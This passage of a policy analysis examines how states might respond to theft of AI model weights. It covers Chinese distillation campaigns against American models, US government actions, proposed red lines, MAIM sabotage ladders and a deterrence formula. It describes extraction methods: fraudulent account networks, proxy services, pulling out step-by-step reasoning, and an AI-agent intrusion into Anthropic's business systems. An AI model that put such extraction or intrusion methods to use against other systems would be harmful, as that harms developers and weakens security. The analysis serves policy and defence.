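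A state can also plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise illegal act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Kurosaki doubts that a hidden compromise of an AI system would meet this standard. The plea would be more convincing if the victim could show that the thief was about to use the model to attack the victim's power grid.

All of this assumes that the victim knows which state was responsible. The United States says a government need not publish its evidence or be absolutely certain, as long as it acts reasonably, whereas the African Union puts the burden of proof on the accuser. A state is responsible for a theft by private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopted the theft as its own. Jensen warns that, on a strict reading of this rule, a government could supply the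 tools, pick the targets and set the date without becoming responsible.

If a foreign AI company stole a model entirely on its own initiative, the victim state could not take countermeasures against that company's government for the theft itself. It could still complain that the government had knowingly let the theft happen. Japan and Austria recognise that states have a general legal duty to prevent such misuse of their territory, but the United States and Britain say that states have not yet established such a duty for cyberspace.

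## How have governments responded to AI thefts so far?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights secret), so governments have never had to decide in public how to respond to such a theft. They have dealt with employees suspected of taking other secrets and with Chinese companies that distilled American models. The United States prosecuted the employees and publicly accused the companies, but by mid-October it had not put any company on its export blacklist for distillation.

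### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

The leading developers are not well protected against foreign governments. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times published *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The article cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

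A successful theft might also stay secret for years, as Buckeye's use of NSA tools did. A company might not notice that someone had copied its weights, and a government that did notice might prefer to watch the thief rather than warn him. A November report on Chinese AI by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have said. Still, American officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying American AI, which gave them many opportunities to mention any stolen weights they knew of, but they complained of distillation instead.

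### Insiders and intruders

In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The engineer, Linwei Ding, had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a model's weights. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The Justice Department treated the case as one man's crime, much as it had treated Harry Gold's work as a courier for the atomic spies.

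In October 2026 TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, though a recording device could still capture plans and research ideas.

The same month, eSecurity Planet reported that the security startup Cathedral had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral's researchers said their AI agents entered through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

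The Cathedral intrusion was a dispute between two companies, so it doesn't show how one government would treat another. But it suggests that a foreign intelligence service might begin by using a company's salary records and internal messages to work out which employees have access to the weights, and perhaps which of them are unhappy.

### How the distillation campaigns worked

Only distillation has become an open dispute between governments. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington research group, describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model: having it write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning for the new model to imitate, remove errors from training data, or grade the new model's answers during training. Many companies distil their own models, and some let customers distil them too. American officials object to the Chinese campaigns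 because the developers used false accounts and go-betweens to evade the American companies' restrictions.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million. Commercial proxy services ran the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones to make them harder to spot. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours. CNAS adds that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly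 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Nobody knows how much the Chinese companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American developers in January 2025, used about 6.4 billion tokens in an important stage of training in which a model imitates good answers. CNAS says that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that amount by "orders of magnitude", but on these figures a third would be roughly eight to 21 times as much, which is still a lot of data. To measure its effect, someone would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the extracted answers. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not bother to extract the answers for nothing, and that is a good reason to think distillation helped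 them.

### What the United States did

The main American response began in April 2026. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The next day the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 24 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal message to Beijing.

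In the memorandum, Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies and help them improve their defences. He was vaguer about punishment, committing the government only to "explore a range of measures". Companies also wanted to warn one another about suspicious accounts, but Just Security notes that they held back because American competition law might forbid it.

H.R. 8283 would go further than the memorandum. Officials would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". They would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of organisations that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze the companies' property. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president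 who can delay sanctions can offer to drop them if the campaigns stop.

The bill had still not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. By then, the accusations had become more specific. On 22 July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot published K3's weights five days later anyway.

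On 8 September the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker accusation than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns.

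The agencies also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, which cannot be established from the public evidence. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI gives that model's weights away. These details do not refute the main accusation, which fits what three American companies had separately reported, but they are a reason not to rely on every claim the agencies made.

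The agencies' three immediate recommendations were all defensive. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful. Altering answers resembles how the CIA reportedly supplied doctored chips to Line X, although the agencies made their recommendation public.

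Congress kept producing proposals in the autumn. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, advise companies on defending against these attacks. On 20 November, the two House committees published a report that accused Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to catch up. They recommended penalties for those responsible, presumably because they thought the existing ones were too weak.

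Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been renting. The rule could hurt those companies badly. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). But the rule is not clearly a response to distillation, because it closes a gap in the restrictions that the United States has placed on chip sales to China since 2022. It might well have come into force even if no Chinese company had distilled an American model.

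### China's replies and the Trump–Xi meetings

China denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" after the September advisory if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Chinese officials presumably meant retaliation in general, not the legal remedy of the same name.

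Governments accused of spying usually deny it, but here China could also defend the conduct itself. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. The investigation reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The people involved probably did not think they were taking part in a secret theft, since they wrote about it so openly.

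The dispute did not stop President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, from meeting twice. Axios had warned that the April memorandum could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing, but they met there on 14 May. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed limits on AI and signed nothing. Xi's visit to Washington also went ahead, about two weeks after the three agencies named the six companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthrough. They also extended their trade truce by two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

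The trade truce may help explain why the United States did so little about distillation. As part of the truce, Washington had already suspended a rule that extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension, which runs until November 2026, shows that Washington was willing to relax export controls in return for calm on trade. No public evidence shows that officials held back sanctions over distillation for the same reason, but the wish to prolong the truce would have been an obvious motive.

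### The argument over sanctions

*The Case for Imposing Costs*, published in Just Security, is the most detailed proposal for a tougher response. It argues that technical defences alone will fail because a Chinese company that distils an American model gains a great deal and risks almost nothing. The response would have three phases, giving each company a chance to stop before the penalties get worse.

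1. The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuse licences to supply them.
2. The president would declare a national emergency and create a sanctions programme for the theft of AI capabilities. American cloud companies could no longer sell the three developers computing power for training. The government would freeze the assets of the proxy services and of individual executives and engineers who took part.
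3. If the campaigns continued, the United States would freeze the developers' own assets and threaten foreign companies that supplied them with computing power or American chips.

At every stage, Washington would tell the companies what they had to do to get the measures lifted, such as dismantling their networks of false accounts.

Zhipu's experience gives reason to doubt the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, is one of the six companies that the agencies accused in September 2026. They say it had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by the middle of that year. The listing punished something else, so Zhipu could not have escaped it by giving up distillation, but the case shows that a company can keep distilling while listed. Just Security concedes that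 listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions.

Later phases would have more effect but also do more damage to Americans. The House committees found that companies from startups to the largest corporations were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, and they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. If the government froze a Chinese developer's assets, American customers could have trouble paying for its services or licensing its models. Penalties for three companies, or even six, would not undo the spread of capabilities among Chinese developers, since one company can publish a model and another can distil it.

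China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. Just Security notes that the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. Critics could call the policy hypocritical, because American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. Running thousands of false accounts to evade a ban is different from copying public web pages, but the objection could still make allies less willing to join in sanctions. The objection would be much weaker if someone had broken into a data centre and copied a secret file.

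By late November the companies' own defences seemed to be having some effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one such safeguard at Anthropic, which stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets this model match others about three times its size.

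### How the response compares with the three degrees of change

The response to distillation falls short even of degree (a), harsher punishment of the ordinary kind. The United States answered SolarWinds with expulsions and sanctions, but it answered distillation only with warnings and a diplomatic protest. Zhou found in mid-October that the United States had not put anyone on the Entity List for distillation. H.R. 8283 could raise the response to (a) by making lasting sanctions easier to impose.

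Some of the language sounds more like degree (b), in which the victim publicly classes the theft with hostile acts. Kratsios wrote of "malicious exploitation", and the bill's sponsors want a public list of "attackers". But computer security specialists use "attack" for almost any attempt to misuse a system, including guessing a password. The memorandum and the bill treat distillation as a threat to national security, yet the bill's strongest penalties are export controls and frozen assets, which governments already use against spies. No one in government appears to have proposed degree (c), the use of force.

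### Why distillation is a weak test

A mild response to distillation does not show that the United States would respond mildly to the theft of weights. A thief gets every ability the model has, including those a distiller would not think to ask about. A thief could also take an unreleased model, which a distiller cannot reach.

A developer whose model is being distilled can also do more to protect itself than one whose weights have been stolen. It can close accounts or change its model's answers, so that the distiller has to find another way in. After a weight theft, the loss would already be complete, so a government under pressure to act could not simply tell the company to improve its defences.

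Distillation is also harder to blame on a state. The agencies accused six companies and said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. If Chinese intelligence officers had broken into an American data centre, the United States could accuse their government directly, though it might still lack the legal basis for a strong response. Distillation also takes place over months, in millions of exchanges that look much like ordinary use, so there is no single moment when a president learns that a model has been stolen.

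One finding complicates this distinction. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete software exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. If distillation was largely responsible, Zhipu had already taken something close to a frontier model's hacking ability, and the United States had responded with an advisory. But Zhipu has its own researchers, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the model's skill came from American models' answers.

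Some of the reasons for restraint would still apply after a weight theft. The United States would still depend on Chinese minerals, and American companies would still use Chinese models. A president with a summit in two weeks would have the same reasons to keep the dispute small, unless the government feared the stolen model more than losing the summit.

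## What would a red line against weight theft have to say?

The United States worked out its response to distillation after it had happened, and had never told China what to expect. With a red line, a government announces the consequences before anyone commits the act. A red line against weight theft would be difficult to word because it would have to cover the thefts that matter but leave out the intrusions that intelligence services attempt all the time. The government that declared it might also want to keep stealing foreign models.

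### The call for a deterrence strategy

The fullest proposal is in *AI Security Priorities*, which urges the United States to adopt a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Fourteen specialists from industry, government and civil society scored priorities at a workshop, and this one came first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. (One heading puts it tenth, which conflicts with both ranking tables.) It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where the scores also reflected each priority's difficulty and how much others were already doing. Individual experts wrote the detailed proposal separately, so the ranking shows that specialists want a deterrence policy but doesn't show whether they agree on its terms.

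The strategy would consist of two documents. The first, detailed and largely classified, would guide government departments in responding to weight theft, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on suppliers and coercion of AI companies' staff, with stronger responses to more serious acts. Officials would derive the second from it, a short public declaration that would be deliberately less specific. The only responses named in the proposal are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. No office in Washington is currently responsible for writing either document.

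The argument for declaring a policy early is that a government without one may still have to escalate after a theft, but will have lost its chance to prevent it. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges several tensions in such a policy. A threat has to be believable, but a government that commits itself too firmly may be stuck with a response that doesn't fit the case. The response has to hurt the thief while keeping other governments sympathetic to the victim. And if the United States declared weights strategic assets, it would advertise their value, and perhaps how poorly companies protect them.

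That last worry seems exaggerated for weights in general, because the same document cites intelligence assessments that rival governments are already targeting American AI. The worry would be more serious if the declaration named particular models, especially unreleased ones.

Others want a forceful response but are less exact about what they would forbid. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls China's methods escalatory and asks for quick, decisive action. It lists direct theft, distillation, sabotage and steps towards nationalisation, and a single threat could hardly cover them all. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025), whose author has often criticised government secrecy, argues instead for better protection and calls on the government to treat AI laboratories as strategic national assets rather than ordinary technology companies.

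*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states could call a rival's attempt to dominate them with superintelligence an "act of war", but it does not use the phrase for theft.

### Which thefts would cross the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterring side must be able to detect a crossing and explain the line clearly. The other four concern the threat, including whether the rival believes it. MIRI wrote the list to assess a different proposal, but the three conditions about the red line also apply to weight theft.

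Weight theft is easy to explain, since a thief either has the file or does not. It is harder to detect, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its model. What the drafters include in the red line determines whether a rival could get the same benefit without crossing it.

States drawing a red line would first have to decide which models it protects, and they could borrow tests from export controls. The American rule of January 2025, since rescinded, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, according to a summary reposted on 网易, a Chinese web portal. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same threshold. They also cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters or is among the ten most capable in the world (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

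Size is the worst test of which models a red line should cover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the global top ten. A training compute threshold is easy to state, but it goes out of date as developers use more compute, until copying a mediocre old model crosses the line just as copying the best one does. A capability ranking stays current, but outsiders cannot rank a model they have never seen.

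That gap is serious because unreleased models may be the ones most worth protecting. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies future products still being tested and specialised models that help with AI research as especially valuable to China. A government could not list these publicly without revealing that they exist. It could instead declare that the line covers any secret model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and let the protection lapse once an open-weight model is equally capable.

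The drafters would also have to decide whether to protect anything besides weights. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China, lists training algorithms, tacit knowledge and chips as other things China may want to steal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a rival advances by steps too small to justify a response. They are writing about AI development, but a thief could also work in small steps, taking source code one month and training methods the next. However, a line that protected know-how might also apply to an engineer who joined a foreign company and remembered what he had learned. A line limited to weights would miss some serious thefts, but a government could defend it more easily.

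Including distillation would undermine the red line from the start, because the United States would have to either punish conduct that it has so far answered mostly with warnings or show that it would not enforce the line.

Even so, Americans often speak of distillation as theft or spying. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "theft via distillation". The Washington Examiner headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* refers to the April memorandum on distillation. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports action against large-scale distillation but warns Congress not to discourage legitimate research. A red line would certainly need at least as tight a definition as a sanctions bill does.

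Chinese officials would probably not accept that distillation is theft. China's commerce ministry treats installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. It does not treat letting foreigners use the model through an app or programming interface as an export, because the technology stays in China. By that reasoning, a company that distils a model is using a service rather than taking technology, although the ministry was not discussing distillation.

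The government would also have to decide whether the red line covers attempted theft. If it does, the government has to respond to every failed break-in, or be seen ignoring some, and it has to guess what the intruders wanted. If only completed thefts count, a thief can keep trying at no extra risk. A reasonable compromise would be to count an attempt once the intruder has begun to copy the weights. A thief who copies slowly to avoid notice may need weeks, so the owner would have some chance of catching him partway through.

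The line should apply however the weights are stolen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a researcher at an American company might visit a rival country and face pressure to reveal confidential ideas before officials let him leave. A government that bribed or coerced an employee into copying the weights would be as responsible as one that hacked in. But an employee might act alone and then offer the weights to a foreign government. To cover that case, the declaration could forbid governments from knowingly acquiring or running stolen weights, which would also bar them from buying a model that somebody else had stolen.

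The government would then have to decide how much proof it needs. *AI Security Priorities* says that American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove publicly. The strategy would therefore have to settle in advance what to do if the accused government denies the theft. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so a thief might leave evidence that points to someone else.

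A declaration should also specify how involved a foreign government must be for a theft to count as a hostile act by that state. According to Just Security, the model-theft bill would require officials to document any material help that foreign governments gave to the companies responsible for distillation. The September advisory claimed only that Beijing was probably aware of what the companies were doing. Probable awareness would be a poor basis for treating a theft as a hostile act by China.

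### Precise and vague declarations

Two invented declarations show how much the wording matters.

- **Precise:** "If a foreign government copies or knowingly acquires the secret weights of an American AI model trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the United States will expel that government's intelligence officers and freeze the assets of the agency responsible."
- **Vague:** "The United States will regard the theft of critical AI technology as a hostile act and will respond at a time and in a manner of its choosing."

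A precise red line tells a foreign government which files it must not steal. But it also suggests that stealing slightly smaller models is acceptable, and it lets an intelligence service work out the penalty in advance. A few expulsions and some frozen assets might seem acceptable in exchange for the best model in the world. A vague red line hides the penalty, but Chinese officials would have to guess whether "critical AI technology" includes source code and whether "theft" includes distillation.

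Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. But they concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to influence anyone, because people disagree about what the term means.

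A red line against attacking the power grid is a poor model for one against weight theft. Attackers know that cutting off electricity to millions would provoke a severe response, even if they don't know the exact threshold. A spy who copies model weights has no such warning, because his own service has committed similar thefts for decades with few consequences, so he needs to know that stealing weights would be treated differently.

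It would therefore make sense to be precise about the forbidden act and vague about the response. *AI Security Priorities* similarly recommends that the government signal its red lines clearly but keep its options for responding private. But a response can be too vague. In April 2026, the White House promised only to explore ways of holding distillers accountable, and IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* asked for specific mechanisms instead.

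### Would the declaring state stop stealing weights?

The proposed deterrence strategy concerns American models and does not require the United States to stop stealing foreign ones. But if Washington declared weight theft a hostile act, any American theft of a Chinese model would be hostile by the same definition, and Beijing could cite that definition to justify its response.

An exception for thefts that serve national security, like the one in the existing American rule on trade secrets, would leave the red line prohibiting very little. Almost any government, including China's, could say that it wanted a frontier model for defence.

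The alternative is a mutual promise not to steal weights. The United States would give up little for now, since it leads in AI and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. China would give up more. Wildeford and Delaney think that it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive if its own industry fell behind. China would presumably want something in return, such as access to advanced chips.

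China's interest in such a bargain depends partly on how much it values its own models, and its draft export controls suggest that it values them more and more. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The AI entries include large models, agents and computing clusters. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of these technologies, license them for use abroad or come under foreign control.

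The draft would ban the export of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said China needed to keep core technologies from leaving the country now that it exports technology as well as importing it. In July, officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

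China has also changed its position. In January 2025 its commerce ministry objected when the United States extended export controls to model parameters, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* reported. Less than two years later, China proposed its own controls with the same threshold as the American ones, 10^26 calculations. The United States has dropped its version, and sharing a threshold does not mean the two countries agree about theft. But the threshold would give negotiators a definition that neither government could easily call unreasonable. They could discuss it privately in the dialogue on advanced AI they set up in September.

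The draft is weaker evidence about spying than it might seem, because export controls restrict companies that send technology abroad, not foreigners who steal it. 荣 traces the controls partly to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and then agreed to be bought by Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. It therefore seems at least as worried about companies taking their technology abroad as about foreign intelligence services.

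Beijing also doesn't want to keep every good model at home. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not restrict the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed, within a week of the announcement, the registration for releasing models openly. An American spy has no reason to steal open models, but might want Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and above the size threshold, or a model that a Chinese company has not released. If Chinese companies began to keep their best work secret, the United States would give up more by promising not to steal it, and China would have more reason to ask for that promise.

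### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues would base the main red line on how a country develops AI, not on theft. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a country that lets thousands of AI systems design better AI without human help, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. Even if this made research only ten times as fast, the country would make a decade of progress in a year. It might then build weapons that no rival could resist, or lose control of its AI. Either result would threaten other countries' survival. The paper argues that they would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and that a government that expected this would not start it.

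The threat works only if rivals know what is happening in each other's laboratories, so the proposed ladder of responses starts with espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. The example ladder places stolen model weights with covert sabotage, one step above espionage.

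That placement supports the view that taking weights is more serious than ordinary spying. But it also makes the theft a possible response when someone else crosses a red line, which is nearly the opposite of what *AI Security Priorities* proposes. A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from one of the paper's authors, explains that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' capabilities, and that stealing the leader's weights narrows the gap without destroying anything.

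Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against trying to make laboratories secure against a rival superpower. They think this would take years, drive away foreign researchers and make an attack on the laboratories more likely. They would protect weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. Their proposed international red line on weights would forbid companies to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist, so a country could obey it and still steal such a model for itself.

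### The dispute over MAIM's red line

Critics doubt that anyone could recognise a bid for dominance in time. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a rival has to decide how much progress is too much. MIRI adds that acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software unaided, are only a short step from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

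MIRI also considers the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to observe. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

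Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers as much intelligence as possible about the other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. A red line against weight theft would also fail if the thief's government had never taken it seriously.

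Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is specific enough for a red line, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors on their own looks quite different from ordinary research. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave room to respond. If that time turned out to be shorter, governments could agree on earlier red lines. They also think that rivals could refine a vague line through continuing talks, and that a mild act of sabotage could signal that a country had gone too far.

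Anthropic's recent progress supports the critics on this point. By METR's rough estimate, the company doubled its pace, yet it would still be on the safe side of the line because none of the AI work measured was fully autonomous. Foreign spies would have to judge such progress with much less information than METR had, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a data centre.

Weight theft is a much better subject for a red line in this respect, because the owner can investigate its own computers and the evidence concerns whether someone copied a file, rather than a forecast of what a laboratory might achieve.

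### Observing without taking

Both MAIM and Mazarr's alternative depend on governments continuing to spy on foreign laboratories. A red line against weight theft would be compatible with them only if it forbade taking a model but allowed a rival to find out how capable the model was.

On paper, the declaration could easily separate weight theft from other espionage by applying only when someone copied the weights. A spy can judge a laboratory's progress by reading its test results, research plans and internal messages. A spy who got far enough into the network might even question the model on the company's own computers. The ordinary rules of espionage could still cover all of this, since none of it involves copying the weights.

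Both kinds of intruder begin the same way, by stealing an employee's password or exploiting a flaw in the company's software. Then they explore the network and try to get more access. A company that discovers an intruder at this stage cannot tell which kind it has found, and the intruder's orders may change once he sees what he can reach. He could also be preparing to damage the model.

The distinction becomes clearer near the weights. A company could keep the weights on separate machines that hold no messages or test results, so that an intruder there would have fewer innocent explanations. It could also limit how fast data leaves those machines, which would give it more time to notice a copy in progress. A red line against breaking into those machines would permit less spying than a red line against copying the weights, but it would be easier to enforce.

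Governments could also let one another check on AI developers without espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a data centre's code and commands and report only whether the developer was keeping to its declared limits, without revealing the code or the weights. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missiles. They call AI inspections speculative, and a laboratory would be reluctant to let a rival's software near its best model. But if such inspections worked, a foreign spy with access to the machines that stored the weights could no longer plausibly claim to be there only to observe.

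## Would a threat of retaliation prevent the theft?

A threat of retaliation might discourage a government with only a mild interest in a rival's AI model, but it probably would not stop one that badly wanted the weights and doubted that the victim would carry out the threat. Discouraging an act by threatening to retaliate is called deterrence by punishment, and discouraging it by making it unlikely to succeed is called deterrence by denial. An advantage of denial against weight theft is that it works even if the victim never identifies the thief.

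### A simple formula

A government deciding whether to steal a model can compare what it expects to gain with the punishment it expects to suffer. The threat deters it if

p × V < d × a × f × C

- **p** is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- **V** is the value of the weights to the thief, beyond what he could get anyway by waiting for an open-weight model.
- **d** is the chance that the victim detects the theft.
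- **a** is the chance of attribution, meaning that a victim who has detected the theft works out who did it.
- **f** is the chance of follow-through, meaning that the victim then carries out its threat.
- **C** is the cost of the punishment to the thief, in the same units as V.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.5, V is 100, d is 0.6, a is 0.7 and f is 0.5. The thief expects to gain 50, and his chance of being punished is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.21. To deter him, C has to be more than 50 ÷ 0.21, or about 238. The punishment has to hurt more than twice as much as the weights are worth, because the thief has a 79 percent chance of escaping it.

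| Change to the example | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 238 |
| Weights ten times as valuable (V = 1,000) | 2,381 |
| Chance of success halved (p = 0.25) | 119 |
| Chance of attribution halved (a = 0.35) | 476 |
| Follow-through much less likely (f = 0.1) | 1,190 |

If the weights become ten times as valuable, the victim cannot deter theft simply by threatening ten times the punishment, because larger threats can be harder to believe. Expelling a few diplomats would do the victim little harm, so the thief can believe that threat. Cutting off most trade would hurt both countries, so the thief might reasonably think it a bluff. If the larger threat were only a tenth as believable, the thief's estimate of the chance of punishment would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the expected punishment would not change. Threats are therefore least useful for the models that most need protection, such as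 an unreleased one that greatly speeds up AI research.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the victim is as likely to discover and punish a failed attempt as a successful one. It also treats a state as a single decision-maker, although an intelligence service might get the credit for a stolen model while the country's exporters suffer the sanctions. Every number in the formula is the thief's own estimate, so if a victim secretly becomes very good at catching spies, that skill deters no one until other governments learn of it.

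### Why the thief might doubt the threat

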